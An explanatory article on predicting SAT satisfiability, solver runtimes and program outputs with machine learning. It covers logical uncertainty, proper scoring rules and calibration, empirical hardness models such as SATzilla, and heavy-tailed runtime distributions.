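# Machine-learned prediction of satisfiability, solver runtime and program outputs

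## What does it mean to assign a probability to the result of a computation?

A machine-learned predictor of computations is a statistical model that estimates the result of a calculation without carrying it out. Researchers have trained such models to estimate whether a logical formula has a solution, how long a program will take to find one, and what a piece of code will print. The resulting probabilities represent logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a statement whose truth follows from what one already knows, but which one has not had time to work out. A weather forecaster, by contrast, is uncertain about tomorrow's rain because the data on the atmosphere are incomplete.

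Leyton-Brown, Hoos and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding the Empirical Hardness of NP-Complete Problems*, give a small formula that will serve as an example:

(v₁ ∨ ¬v₂ ∨ v₄) ∧ (¬v₁ ∨ ¬v₃ ∨ v₄)

The symbols ∨, ∧ and ¬ stand for "or", "and" and "not". Each of the four variables v₁ to v₄ can be true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause is a group of literals joined by "or", so a clause is true when at least one of its literals is. The formula is true when every clause is. A choice of values that makes a formula true is a satisfying assignment, and a formula that has one is satisfiable. This formula is satisfiable. For example, it is true when v₁ and v₂ are true and v₃ and v₄ are false, because v₁ makes the first clause true and ¬v₃ makes the second true. Of the 16 possible assignments, 12 satisfy the formula, because each of the two clauses rules out only two.

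More clauses rule out more assignments. With three variables, there are eight assignments and eight ways to place the negations in a clause that uses all three variables. Each of these clauses excludes a different assignment, so a formula containing all eight clauses is unsatisfiable. With 400 variables, there are too many assignments to check one by one, so people use a solver, a program that determines whether a formula is satisfiable.

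Satisfiability is NP-complete. As Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2019) explain in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, this means that any search for a certificate (an object that lets anyone check an answer quickly) can be turned into a search for a satisfying assignment. All known algorithms for satisfiability need exponential time on the worst formulas, but solvers often take only seconds on formulas from hardware and software verification that have hundreds of thousands of variables.

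The solver's own runtime is a second kind of fact that one might want to predict. A deterministic solver has no freedom: the formula and the current state of the search settle each step, and so they settle how many steps there will be. (A solver that makes random choices behaves the same way once one fixes the seed of its random-number generator. The time on the clock varies a little with the machine, but the number of steps does not.)

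Program outputs are the third kind. For example, a program might start from 27, halve the number if it is even or triple it and add one if it is odd, repeat this until it reaches 1, and print the number of steps. Few readers will know whether the printed number is even or odd, although arithmetic determined the answer, 111, before anyone wrote the program.

### Logical omniscience

Standard probability theory cannot represent a reader's uncertainty about the result of a computation. It spreads a total probability of 1 over the ways the world could be, and the probability of a statement is the share that falls on the worlds where the statement is true. A logical truth has probability 1 because it is true in every world, and a contradiction has probability 0 because it is true in none. "This formula is satisfiable" and "the program that starts from 27 prints an odd number" are each either a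 logical truth or a contradiction, so each must have probability 1 or 0. A credence is the probability that a reasoner or a model assigns to a statement, and the requirement that credences in all logical truths equal 1 is called logical omniscience.

The usual defence of the requirement is a betting argument. Suppose that a person with credence p in a statement will pay anything below p × $10 for a ticket worth $10 if the statement is true. Someone with credence 0.5 that the program prints an even number will then pay $4.90 for a ticket on "even". The program prints 111 in every world that obeys arithmetic, so the buyer is certain to lose $4.90, and a credence that commits its holder to a certain loss looks irrational. A parallel argument uses accuracy instead of money. In every one of those worlds, a credence of 0 in "even" would have been closer to the truth than 0.5.

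Both arguments depend on which worlds one counts. *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, a 1967 paper by the philosopher Ian Hacking, considers a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π. To obey the theory fully, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking's solution was to count the worlds that are possible for that person, that is, those the person has not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning. For someone who has not worked through the sequence from 27, a world in which the answer is even remains possible, and the ticket pays in that world, so the loss is no longer certain given what the buyer knows. Working through the sequence rules out that world, much as looking out of the window rules out the worlds in which it is raining, and from then on a credence of 0.5 would be a mistake.

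Haim Gaifman took a related position in a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources. He describes a reasoner who has credences over a limited set of sentences. These credences need to respect only the logical relations that a bounded amount of deduction can uncover.

These proposals justify being uncertain about logical facts, but they barely constrain the probabilities. Anyone who sees that a number must be either odd or even must have credences in the two that add up to 1. Hacking's rule requires little more than that, so it allows a credence of 0.9 in "odd" as well as 0.5. Later researchers have tried to determine which probabilities are good ones. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about the outputs of long-running computations, and revises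 these probabilities over time. The paper proves that the algorithm learns patterns of truth and falsehood, often long before it has the resources to check the individual statements. However, the algorithm is a theoretical construction and is far too slow to use on real problems.

### Where a trained predictor gets its numbers

Machine learning predicts the result of a computation using solved problems of the same kind. An instance is one concrete problem, such as a formula or a program with its input. An instance distribution is the random process or collection that supplies the instances. Leyton-Brown and colleagues use a simple one. They fix the number of variables and the number of clauses, pick three variables at random for each clause, and negate each with probability one half. Selsam and colleagues draw formulas from a distribution, run an existing solver on each to get the true answer,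 train a model on the formulas paired with their answers, and test it on new formulas without giving it the answers. The same method works for runtimes. Leyton-Brown and colleagues use the term "empirical hardness model" for a model that predicts a solver's runtime from properties of the instance that are quick to compute.

The difficulty of prediction depends heavily on the distribution of instances. Prediction is trivial when the base rate, the share of instances for which the answer is yes, is close to zero or one. Random formulas with few clauses per variable are almost always satisfiable and those with many almost never are, so prediction is difficult mainly in the narrow range between, called the phase transition. Selsam and colleagues point out that it is easy to construct distributions on which crude statistics of the formula predict satisfiability perfectly. Their generator produces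 pairs of formulas that differ in a single literal, one satisfiable and one not, which fixes the base rate at one half and removes most of the easy clues.

### Scoring a credence

Because the solver determines the correct answer, we can grade these credences as meteorologists grade forecasts of rain. One test is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) gives the standard illustration: in the long run, 30% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster assigns a probability of 30% happen. Similarly, about 30% of the formulas for which a well-calibrated satisfiability predictor outputs 0.3 are satisfiable.

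The other common measures average a penalty over all the forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the answer is yes and 0.64 if it is no. Scores run from 0, the best, to 1, the worst. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), which introduced the measure, added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice the modern ones and run from 0 to 2. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

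Brier's worry was that forecasters hedge, or play the system, when the scoring method makes it pay to announce something other than what they believe. The squared error removes the temptation. Suppose that the answer is yes for a share π of some group of instances and that the forecaster states q for all of them. The average penalty is

π(1 − q)² + (1 − π)q² = (q − π)² + π(1 − π).

The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when q equals π, so the expected penalty is lowest only when the forecaster states π. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a score with this property strictly proper. The log score is also strictly proper. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, also lists the more obvious penalty |outcome − q|, which is not strictly proper and can reward exaggeration. If the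 true share is 0.7, the average penalty under that rule is 0.42 for a forecast of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a forecast of 1.

Proper scoring rules matter for training as well as for grading. Selsam and colleagues train their network by minimising the log score over millions of formulas. Waghmare and Ziegel show that, whatever information a forecaster has about each case, it gets the lowest average score by stating the frequency of the outcome among cases that share that information. If the information is the entire formula, this frequency is always 0 or 1, because the same formula always has the same answer, and the ideal predictor would be a solver. A trained predictor outputs intermediate probabilities such as 0.8 because it uses only a handful of the formula's properties, or has a limited number of steps to process it, and within those limits it cannot distinguish some satisfiable formulas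 from some unsatisfiable ones.

### Calibrated and uninformative

A predictor can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones. If 500 of 1,000 formulas are satisfiable, a predictor that outputs 0.5 for every formula is perfectly calibrated, because exactly half of the formulas that receive 0.5 are satisfiable. Its Brier score is 0.25.

A second predictor uses a property that is quick to compute to split the formulas into two halves of 500. It outputs 0.8 for the first half, where 400 formulas are satisfiable, and 0.2 for the second, where 100 are. It is perfectly calibrated too. Its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 in each half, and so 0.16 overall. The table also includes an overconfident predictor that uses the same split, and a solver.

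| Predictor | Output | Calibrated? | Brier score | Log score (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 for all | yes | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Split | 0.8 or 0.2 | yes | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Overconfident split | 0.99 or 0.01 | no | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Solver | 1 or 0, always right | yes | 0 | 0 |

The first two predictors differ in informativeness, the degree to which a predictor sorts instances into groups with different frequencies. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the standard way of splitting a score into miscalibration, discrimination (another word for informativeness) and the uncertainty of the outcomes themselves. For the Brier score, uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.25. Discrimination, which is subtracted, is the average squared distance between each group's frequency and the base rate, here 0.3² = 0.09. Miscalibration, which is added, is the average squared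 distance between the predictor's output for a group and that group's actual frequency. The second predictor therefore scores 0.25 − 0.09 + 0 = 0.16. The overconfident predictor has the same discrimination, but its miscalibration adds 0.19², or about 0.036, to its score.

The third row also shows why accuracy alone can mislead. If any output above 0.5 counts as "satisfiable", the second and third predictors are both right on 80% of the formulas. The overconfident predictor has a better Brier score than the constant one, but its log score is clearly worse because the log penalty is unbounded. A forecast of 0.99 that turns out wrong receives a penalty of 4.6 under the log score and 0.98 under the Brier score. All strictly proper scores rank the same forecast best, but they can rank imperfect forecasts differently.

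Brier noted in 1950 that forecasts can match observed frequencies without being useful, and that one also has to know how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 1. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run whatever the outcomes are, so a good calibration record does not prove expertise.

A Brier score also means little without the base rate. If only 1% of formulas are satisfiable, a predictor that always outputs 0.01 scores 0.0099 without distinguishing one formula from another. On a balanced set, always outputting the base rate gives a much worse score of 0.25, so balanced sets are a more revealing test.

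In the example, two perfectly calibrated predictors give different probabilities for the same formula. Each formula in the first half receives 0.5 from one predictor and 0.8 from the other. Both figures are correct as frequencies, since half of all 1,000 formulas are satisfiable and so are 80% of the 500 in the first half, but any given formula is either satisfiable or not. The Brier score favours 0.8 on average over many formulas, which does not establish that 0.8 is the right credence for a particular one. This is called the problem of the single case.

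## Can a solver's running time be predicted before it runs?

Trained models can predict how long a solver will take on a new formula, often to within a factor of about three and usually with a small fraction of the computation needed to run the solver. An empirical hardness model estimates the runtime from the solver's record on other formulas. Finding the exact time requires running the solver because, as Xu, Hutter and colleagues point out in *SATzilla* (2008), no fast method determines how long an arbitrary solver will take on an arbitrary formula.

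### Building the model

There are five steps:

1. Draw formulas from an instance distribution, run the solver on each, and record the runtime r. Stop any run that reaches a fixed time limit.
2. Compute the features of each formula. A feature is a number that is cheap to obtain, such as the number of clauses.
3. Replace each runtime by its logarithm, y = log₁₀ r.
4. Fit a function f that maps the features x of each formula to a value close to its y.
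5. For a new formula, compute the features and evaluate f. The predicted runtime is 10 to the power f(x).

The logarithm matters because runtimes vary so much. On formulas from the international SAT competitions, the solver Minisat 2.0 takes from under a hundredth of a second to more than an hour. If a model were fitted to raw seconds, a 100-second error would count the same on a one-second formula as on a one-hour formula. On the logarithmic scale, errors count as ratios, so predicting 10 seconds for a one-second run is as bad as predicting 1,000 seconds for a 100-second run.

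### What the features measure

Hutter, Xu and colleagues (2012), in *Algorithm Runtime Prediction*, describe 138 features for satisfiability.

| Group | Number | What the features describe |
|---|---|---|
| Problem size | 7 | Variables and clauses, before and after a program simplifies the formula |
| Graphs | 29 | How variables and clauses are connected, such as how many clauses each variable appears in |
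| Balance | 13 | Positive against negative literals; share of clauses with one, two or three literals |
| Closeness to Horn form | 6 | Clauses with at most one positive literal |
| Tree-search probes | 7 | What happens when a solver starts to fix variables one after another |
| Linear programming | 6 | The solution of an easier problem in which variables can take values between 0 and 1 |
| Local-search probes | 22 | Progress of two solvers that repeatedly change single variables in a complete assignment |
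| Clause-learning probes | 18 | Number and length of the clauses that a solver adds as it learns from dead ends |
| Survey propagation | 18 | Estimated probabilities that a variable must be true, must be false or is free |
| Timing | 12 | How long the other features took to compute |

The formula from the previous section, (v₁ ∨ ¬v₂ ∨ v₄) ∧ (¬v₁ ∨ ¬v₃ ∨ v₄), has four variables and two clauses. Half of its clauses are Horn clauses, because only the second has at most one positive literal. Formulas made up entirely of Horn clauses are easy to solve, so closeness to that form is informative. The formula's variable graph links any two variables that share a clause. It has five of the six possible links, and only the link between v₂ and v₃ is missing.

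Many of these features carry overlapping information. Hutter and colleagues note that, in earlier work, five to ten well-chosen features often gave predictions as good as those from the full set.

### When a probe does part of the computation

Probing features come from running a solver on the formula for a short time, typically two seconds, and recording how the search goes. If the probe used the solver whose runtime we want to predict, and that solver finished within two seconds, the probe would have measured the runtime rather than predicted it. If the solver took longer, the probe would be the first two seconds of the full run.

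Most of the probes in the table are less direct than that. To predict Minisat's running time, Hutter and colleagues use two local-search solvers, which work differently from Minisat and can never prove a formula unsatisfiable. They may find a satisfying assignment, but that shows only that the formula is satisfiable, not how long Minisat will take. The clause-learning probe is closer to Minisat, which also learns clauses. One of the tree-search probes follows a random sample of branches down to a contradiction and uses their average depth to estimate the size of the whole search tree, an approach that goes back to the computer scientist Donald Knuth.

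It seems most useful to compare the time needed to compute the features with the time needed to run the solver. On the competition formulas, Minisat's average recorded runtime was 2,009 seconds. The features that are quicker to compute, which include most of the probes, took 21 seconds on average and gave nearly the same accuracy as the full set, which took 109 seconds. On a set of software-verification formulas, however, Minisat took 0.89 seconds on average and the full set of features took 59, so running the solver would be a faster way to learn its runtime.

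Some predictors don't use probing. *Green ACO* (2026) uses twelve features, all computable in one pass over the clauses, to set a computing budget for the related problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible.

### Ridge regression and random forests

Ridge regression predicts the logarithm of the runtime as a weighted sum, w·φ(x), where φ(x) contains selected features and products of pairs of features. It chooses the weights w that minimise

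Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·φ(xᵢ))² + δ‖w‖².

The first term is the squared error on the training formulas. The second penalises large weights, which keeps the fit stable when several features carry nearly the same information. The constant δ is 0.001 in the experiments below.

A random forest averages the predictions of many regression trees. A regression tree splits the training formulas into two groups by whether some feature is above or below a threshold, then splits each group again, and so on. At each split, the algorithm tries the available features and thresholds and keeps the pair that makes the runtimes within each group as similar as possible, measured by squared distance from the group's mean.

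Suppose four formulas have 3.5, 3.8, 4.2 and 4.4 clauses per variable, and the logarithms of their runtimes are 0, 0.2, 2.0 and 2.4. A threshold between 3.8 and 4.2 gives groups with means of 0.1 and 2.2 and a total squared distance of 0.10. The other two thresholds give totals of 2.4 and 2.7, so the algorithm splits between 3.8 and 4.2. If it stops there, a new formula with 4.3 clauses per variable falls into the second group, and the algorithm predicts a log runtime of 2.2, or about 158 seconds. This is the geometric mean of the group's two runtimes (100 and 251 seconds), which is lower than their ordinary mean of about 176.

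A single deep tree fits the training data too closely, and small changes in the data can produce a very different tree. A forest reduces both problems by growing trees that differ from one another and averaging their predictions. Hutter and colleagues use ten trees. Each tree trains on all the data, but at each split the algorithm can choose only from a random half of the features. The algorithm stops splitting a group once the group is small (five formulas by default). They also draw each split point at random from the gap between two neighbouring feature values instead of using the midpoint, which makes the averaged predictions change more smoothly.

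### How accurate are the predictions?

Hutter and colleagues tested these and other methods on 11 algorithms for satisfiability, integer programming and the travelling salesperson problem. They used 35 pairings of an algorithm with a collection of instances. In the abstract, they call these 35 instance distributions, although several collections appear more than once. They stopped any run that reached one hour. For each pairing, they used 10-fold cross-validation, dividing the instances into ten parts and testing on each part after training on the other nine.

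The error is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual log₁₀ runtime. For Minisat on the competition formulas, where runtimes spanned almost six orders of magnitude, the random forest had an error of 0.47, which corresponds to a factor of 10^0.47, or just under 3. Ridge regression had an error of 1.01, a factor of about 10. A single regression tree had an error of 0.68, so averaging trees helped a good deal. A random forest that used only the original numbers of variables and clauses had an error of 1.01, the same as ridge regression with all the features.

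| Solver and formulas | Ridge regression | Random forest | Forest error as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minisat, competition mix | 1.01 | 0.47 | 3.0 |
| Minisat, industrial | 0.94 | 0.52 | 3.3 |
| Minisat, random | 0.64 | 0.37 | 2.3 |
| Minisat, software verification | 0.35 | 0.08 | 1.2 |
| CryptoMinisat, industrial | 0.94 | 0.72 | 5.2 |
| tnm, satisfiable random | 1.01 | 0.88 | 7.6 |

Random forests were the best method on every satisfiability benchmark. Hutter and colleagues attribute this to trees treating different regions of the data separately, whereas in the other methods formulas of one kind can distort the predictions for another. Ridge regression can also make very large errors on unusual instances. On one mixed set of integer programs, absurd predictions for a few instances raised its error to 270 million on the logarithmic scale. A tree predicts an average of runtimes in its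 training data, so it cannot make such extreme predictions. The advantage of random forests shrank or disappeared on uniform collections, and ridge regression was slightly better on random travelling-salesperson problems.

Randomness probably contributes to the poor result for tnm, a local-search solver that makes random choices. The features contain no information about its random seed, so even a perfect description of the formula would leave some of the variation in running time unexplained.

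The figures make the models look more accurate than they are, because Hutter and colleagues counted any run they had stopped as having taken exactly one hour. A model that predicts an hour for such a formula is scored as exactly right, even if the solver would have needed a week.

### Separate models for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas

A solver can stop as soon as it finds one satisfying assignment, but to show that a formula is unsatisfiable it has to rule out every possible assignment. Runtime therefore tends to depend on a formula's features differently in the two cases. *Hierarchical Hardness Models for SAT* (Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2007) trained one ridge regression on satisfiable formulas and another on unsatisfiable ones, using nine solvers and four distributions of formulas.

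For the solver SatELite on formulas that encode partly filled Latin squares, a single model for all formulas had an error of 0.43. Always picking the better of the two specialised models would reduce the error to 0.25. But picking the wrong one can make the error much larger. The model for satisfiable formulas had an error of 1.49 when applied to every formula, and in the worst case, with the solver SATO, a specialised model had an error of 14.9.

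Nobody knows in advance which model will do better, so the hierarchical model combines them:

predicted log runtime = p · f_sat(x) + (1 − p) · f_unsat(x).

A separate classifier first estimates the probability s that the formula is satisfiable. The weight p is then a function of s and the features,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−v·(x, s))),

and the training procedure chooses the parameters v to minimise the squared error in the final runtime prediction.

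The weight p need not equal s, because it reflects how large each model's errors are on the wrong kind of formula as well as how likely the formula is to be satisfiable. On the Latin-square formulas, the model for satisfiable formulas did much worse on unsatisfiable ones than the model for unsatisfiable formulas did on satisfiable ones. So even if a formula is slightly more likely to be satisfiable than not, it can be better to give more weight to the model for unsatisfiable formulas.

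The combined model reduced SatELite's error on the Latin squares from 0.43 to 0.37. For the solver satz on random formulas with varying numbers of clauses per variable, the error fell from 0.39 to 0.34, close to the 0.33 that a perfect choice would give. At the phase transition, the error fell only from 0.42 to 0.41. The combined model gave essentially no improvement on formulas that encode graph colouring, where the classifier was least accurate.

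Averaging the two models' predictions can produce a running time that is unlikely under both models, a problem that doesn't show up in the error figures. Suppose the model for satisfiable formulas predicts 10 seconds, the other predicts 1,000 seconds, and p is 0.7. The combined prediction is 10^1.6, or about 40 seconds. A predictive distribution with two peaks would describe the likely running times better than any single number.

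### SATzilla

The main practical use of these models has been to choose between solvers. No solver is best on all formulas, and one that is slow on average can be the fastest on a particular kind. SATzilla, the system that Xu, Hutter and colleagues describe, contains several solvers and an empirical hardness model for each. Given a formula, it proceeds as follows:

1. It runs two solvers briefly, to deal with very easy formulas.
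2. It computes the features. If this fails or takes too long, it runs a fixed backup solver.
3. It predicts the runtime of every solver and runs the one with the lowest prediction. If that solver crashes, it runs the next best.

SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition, which had more than 30 entrants, and it won five medals again in 2009, according to Hutter and colleagues. These versions still used ridge regression, which tended to be accurate only to within about a factor of ten. That was enough because SATzilla only needs to identify a fast solver. If it predicts ten times the true runtime for every solver, the ranking is unchanged. The medals are good evidence that the predictions were useful, since the organisers chose the formulas independently, but they are weak evidence that the predicted times were accurate.

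Earlier versions of SATzilla chose a solver by predicting runtimes. The 2012 version instead used random forests to pick the better solver in each pair, and then chose the solver with the most votes.

### Graph networks, text embeddings and updated features

On a large recent benchmark, neural networks that take the formula as a graph have the lowest published errors for small formulas. For larger formulas, the best method tested on that benchmark is still an ensemble of trees that uses an updated version of SATzilla's features.

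The update became necessary because formulas had grown. *Revisiting SATZilla Features in 2024* (Shavit and Hoos, 2024) found that, with a time limit of three minutes per group of features, the 2012 software failed to compute even the basic size features for more than a fifth of the formulas in the 2023 SAT Competition. The updated version computed them for every formula. It uses a newer program to simplify the formulas and newer solvers for some of the probes. With the new features, random forests' errors fell for every solver in the 2022 and 2023 competitions, by up to 26%. For one variant of Kissat, a leading modern solver, the error fell from 0.84 to 0.69, or from a factor of 6.9 to a factor of 4.9.

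*GraphBench* (Stoll, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared these features with message-passing networks, in which each node of a graph repeatedly updates its state from the states of its neighbours. The collection has 107,866 formulas. On the small ones, with up to 3,000 variables and 15,000 clauses, the best network predicted Kissat's runtime with an error of 0.51, compared with 0.64 for the best tree-based method using the updated SATzilla features. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Hutter and colleagues, partly because *GraphBench* counts an unsolved formula as taking ten times the time limit. The networks received only the graph, without probing results or other hand-made features, so a good prediction does not require starting the solver.

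This lead depends on the choice of network design and graph type. Stoll and colleagues tried fourteen combinations on Kissat, and only one beat the trees. On another Kissat variant, the same combination had an error of 0.86, compared with 0.69 for the trees and 0.64 for the best network. The networks also ran out of memory on medium and large formulas, even on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor. On the full collection, the trees predicted Kissat's running time with an error of 0.64.

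Researchers usually score a solver-selection method by how much of the gap it closes between always using the single best solver (0%) and choosing perfectly for every formula (100%). On the small formulas in *GraphBench*, the best network closed 48% of the gap, against 38% for the best method with SATzilla features. A method that used the same features to classify formulas directly by their fastest solver scored −44%, much worse than always using the single best solver. Such a classifier treats all wrong choices alike, whether they add a second or an hour to the running time. An earlier graph network for solver selection, *GraSS* (2024), is harder to compare with these results because it was tested against versions of SATzilla without the probing features.

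Language models are used in this field mostly to represent the formula. *How Long Will My Language Model Run?* (2026) tests them, including Claude Opus 5.5, as direct runtime predictors, but for runs of language models rather than solvers. In *Algorithm Selection with Zero Domain Knowledge via Text Embeddings*, Szeider (2026) shuffles the lines of the file that contains the formula, keeps the first 10,000 characters, and passes them to a general-purpose embedding model from Google, which turns text into a list of 3,072 numbers. The method finds the ten training instances with the most similar numbers and picks the solver that did best on them, giving more weight to the closest instances.

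This beat a random forest with hand-made features on 9 of 11 benchmarks, which cover several kinds of problem. On the two satisfiability benchmarks, the embeddings closed more of the gap than the forest did on a collection of industrial formulas (27% against 20%), but less on a mixed collection from 2012 (68% against 75%). That the method works at all is surprising, since 10,000 characters can be a tiny part of an industrial formula. A plausible explanation is that the embedding picks up which family a formula comes from, and formulas from the same family tend to suit the same solver. If so, the method would help less on a family missing from the training data.

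## How should a runtime forecast express uncertainty?

The fullest way to express uncertainty about a runtime is to give a probability distribution over running times. Hutter and colleagues define a performance model in this way, as a function

f : Θ × F → Δ(ℝ),

where Θ is the set of possible parameter settings of the solver, F is the set of possible feature values, and Δ(ℝ) is the set of probability distributions over the real numbers. However, many earlier models predict only one number, as Hutter and colleagues note in a short version of the paper. Someone who hears only "40 seconds" cannot tell whether a run of an hour would be surprising.

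### Chance and ignorance

A runtime forecast can be spread out because the runtime itself varies or because the forecaster doesn't know what it is. A randomised solver's runtime on a single formula varies by chance from run to run. A deterministic solver takes the same number of steps every time, so any spread in the forecast comes from not knowing that number.

*Dynamic Restart Policies* (Kautz, Horvitz and colleagues, 2002) gives an example in which randomness in the solver and ignorance about the formula lead to the same forecast but call for different actions. Suppose a solver will take either 10 or 100 steps, with equal probability. If the runtime varies randomly and independently from run to run, the best policy is to stop any run that has not finished after 10 steps and restart with a new random seed. Each attempt takes 10 steps and succeeds half the time, so the expected total is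 20 steps, compared with 55 for letting every run finish. If instead half of all formulas always take 10 steps and the other half always take 100, the forecast for a new formula is the same, but restarting after every 10 steps will never solve the harder formulas.

A solver's runtime on a single formula can vary greatly by chance. In *Statistical Regimes and Runtime Prediction*, Hurley and O'Sullivan ran the top three solvers from the 2014 SAT Competition 100 times on each of 300 industrial formulas, with a one-hour limit per run. Only one of the solvers accepted a random seed, so they imitated seeds by renaming the variables and reordering the clauses, which leaves the problem logically unchanged. On one formula, SWDiA5BY took 3.1 seconds in its fastest run and reached the one-hour limit in its slowest. The competition had run each solver once per formula and ranked them by the number of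 formulas solved (231, 228 and 226). Hurley and O'Sullivan concluded that a rerun could have put the three in any order.

The shuffling also shows that whether variation in runtime counts as chance or ignorance depends on what the forecaster knows. A deterministic solver has one fixed runtime on each shuffled file, but the variation between files looks like chance to someone who knows only features that shuffling does not change, such as the number of clauses. Similarly, choosing a randomised solver's seed fixes its runtime on a given file. The practical question is whether another run on the same formula could have a different runtime.

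### The predictive variance of a random forest

Hutter and colleagues use the trees in a random forest to produce a variance as well as a mean. Each leaf (a final group of training formulas) stores the mean and variance of its log runtimes, so tree b gives a mean μ_b and a variance σ_b² for a new formula. To combine B trees, imagine picking one tree Y at random and drawing the log runtime L from that tree's distribution. By the law of total variance,

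Var(L) = E[Var(L | Y)] + Var(E[L | Y]).

The first term is the average variance within the leaves, and the second is the variance of the trees' means. If μ is the average of the means, the forest's predictive variance is

σ² = (1/B) Σ σ_b² + (1/B) Σ (μ_b − μ)².

Suppose one tree predicts a base-10 log runtime with a mean of 2.2 and a variance of 0.04, and another predicts a mean of 1.4 and a variance of 0.10. The combined mean is 1.8, or about 63 seconds. The average variance within the leaves is 0.07, and the disagreement between the trees adds 0.16, for a total of 0.23. The standard deviation is therefore 0.48, which corresponds to a factor of three in runtime. If the log runtime is roughly normal, the solver has about a two-thirds chance of taking between 21 and 190 seconds.

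The spread within a leaf reflects both chance and ignorance, because it includes the effects of random choices and any differences between formulas that the features miss. The model cannot separate these with only one run per formula. Disagreement between trees more clearly reflects ignorance, and more training data would probably reduce it.

Two details of the method limit overconfidence. Hutter and colleagues set a minimum variance of 0.01 for each leaf, since a leaf with a single formula would otherwise have zero variance. The randomly placed split points also make the variance larger for formulas further from the training data.

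In their *Online Appendix for AIJ Article "Algorithm Runtime Prediction"*, Hutter, Xu and colleagues (2013) scored the forecasts by average log-likelihood, which is the log score with its sign reversed, so higher is better. They compared forests with an approximate Gaussian process, which predicts from the runtimes of similar training formulas and also produces a variance. The forest scored higher on 34 of the 35 pairs of algorithm and instance collection. For Minisat on competition formulas, the forest scored −0.33 and the Gaussian process −4.78.

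The forest's typical error on those formulas was 0.47. Giving every formula that same standard deviation would score about −0.66, so the forest's variances seem to contain information about which predictions are less reliable. The Gaussian process had a typical error of 0.92, but its score is about the same as if it had stated a standard deviation of 0.29 for every formula, which suggests that it was badly overconfident. However, counting stopped runs as one-hour runs probably makes the forest's score look better than it should, as with the error figures. A log-likelihood also does not measure how often the true runtime falls within a stated range.

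### Exponential and heavy-tailed runtimes

A mean and a variance can leave out the tail of a runtime distribution, which is its most important part. The survival function S(t), the probability that a run lasts longer than t, describes the whole distribution. For an exponential distribution with mean β, S(t) = e^(−t/β). This is the only continuous distribution in which an unfinished run always has the same chance of finishing in the next minute, however long it has already run. Holger Hoos and Thomas Stützle reported in a 2004 book that it closely fits the runtimes of many well-behaved local-search solvers.

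Later measurements favour the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the runtime is normal. Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017), in *Neural Networks for Predicting Algorithm Runtime Distributions*, ran four satisfiability solvers and one planning program 100 times on each of thousands of instances. For the local-search solver YalSAT, a statistical test rejected the exponential distribution on 14% of the formulas in one collection and 47% in another, but never rejected the lognormal. Wörz and Lorenz present evidence that some local-search methods have long-tailed runtimes, and prove that restarts help such methods under certain technical conditions.

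Backtracking solvers, which fix variables one at a time and undo their choices at dead ends, can have runtime distributions with much heavier tails. *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search* (Gomes, Selman and Crato, 1997) found that distributions with an infinite mean and variance often best described these solvers' running times. *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Gomes, Selman and colleagues, 2000) studied this variability in satisfiability solvers, among others.

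A simple model shows how such a tail can arise. An early wrong choice can send the solver into a part of the search tree that contains no solution. Suppose that the chance of having to search such a part to depth d is 2^(−d), and that searching it takes 4^d steps. Then the chance that a run takes at least t = 4^d steps is

2^(−d) = t^(−1/2).

One run in 100 takes at least 10,000 steps, and one in 1,000 takes at least a million. The threshold rises 100-fold while the chance of reaching it falls only tenfold, so the mean would be infinite if this pattern continued without limit. Real search trees are finite, so the true mean must be finite. Kautz and colleagues explain that researchers still call such a distribution "heavy-tailed" when it fits the data over several orders of magnitude.

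According to *How much backtracking does it take to color random graphs?*, researchers at first attributed heavy-tailed runtimes to many instances being exceptionally hard, rather than to chance. Gomes, Selman and Crato then found heavy tails in repeated randomised runs on a single typical instance, so an unlucky run can be very long even if the instance is not especially hard.

Eggensperger and colleagues found that a lognormal distribution was also the best fit for the runtimes of Spear, a backtracking solver. But they kept only instances that the solver always finished within the time limit, which would have excluded many of the formulas with the most extreme tails.

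When runtimes are heavy-tailed, the mean is a poor guide to a typical run. In 100 runs of Minisat on one industrial formula, Hurley and O'Sullivan measured a median of 6.2 seconds and a mean of 1,456 seconds. That mean counts runs stopped at one hour as taking exactly an hour, so the true mean would be higher. The median is the right figure for deciding whether to wait ten seconds, but budgeting for a computing cluster requires the mean.

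Hurley and O'Sullivan found that random forests usually predicted best when trained and tested on the same summary of each formula's runs. Forests trained on each formula's shortest run were off by about a factor of ten when predicting its longest.

### Learning from capped runs

A run stopped at the time limit shows only that the full runtime is longer than the limit. Such runs are common. Minisat's median recorded runtime on the competition formulas was about one hour, which was the limit, so roughly half of its runs must have reached it.

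Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with incomplete observations of this kind, which are called "censored". It developed partly to predict how long people will live from data that include people who are still alive. Solver data can be more heavily censored than is usual in the field. For comparison, between 7% and 49% of observations are censored in the real datasets used to test *NeuralSurv* (2025), a neural method for survival analysis.

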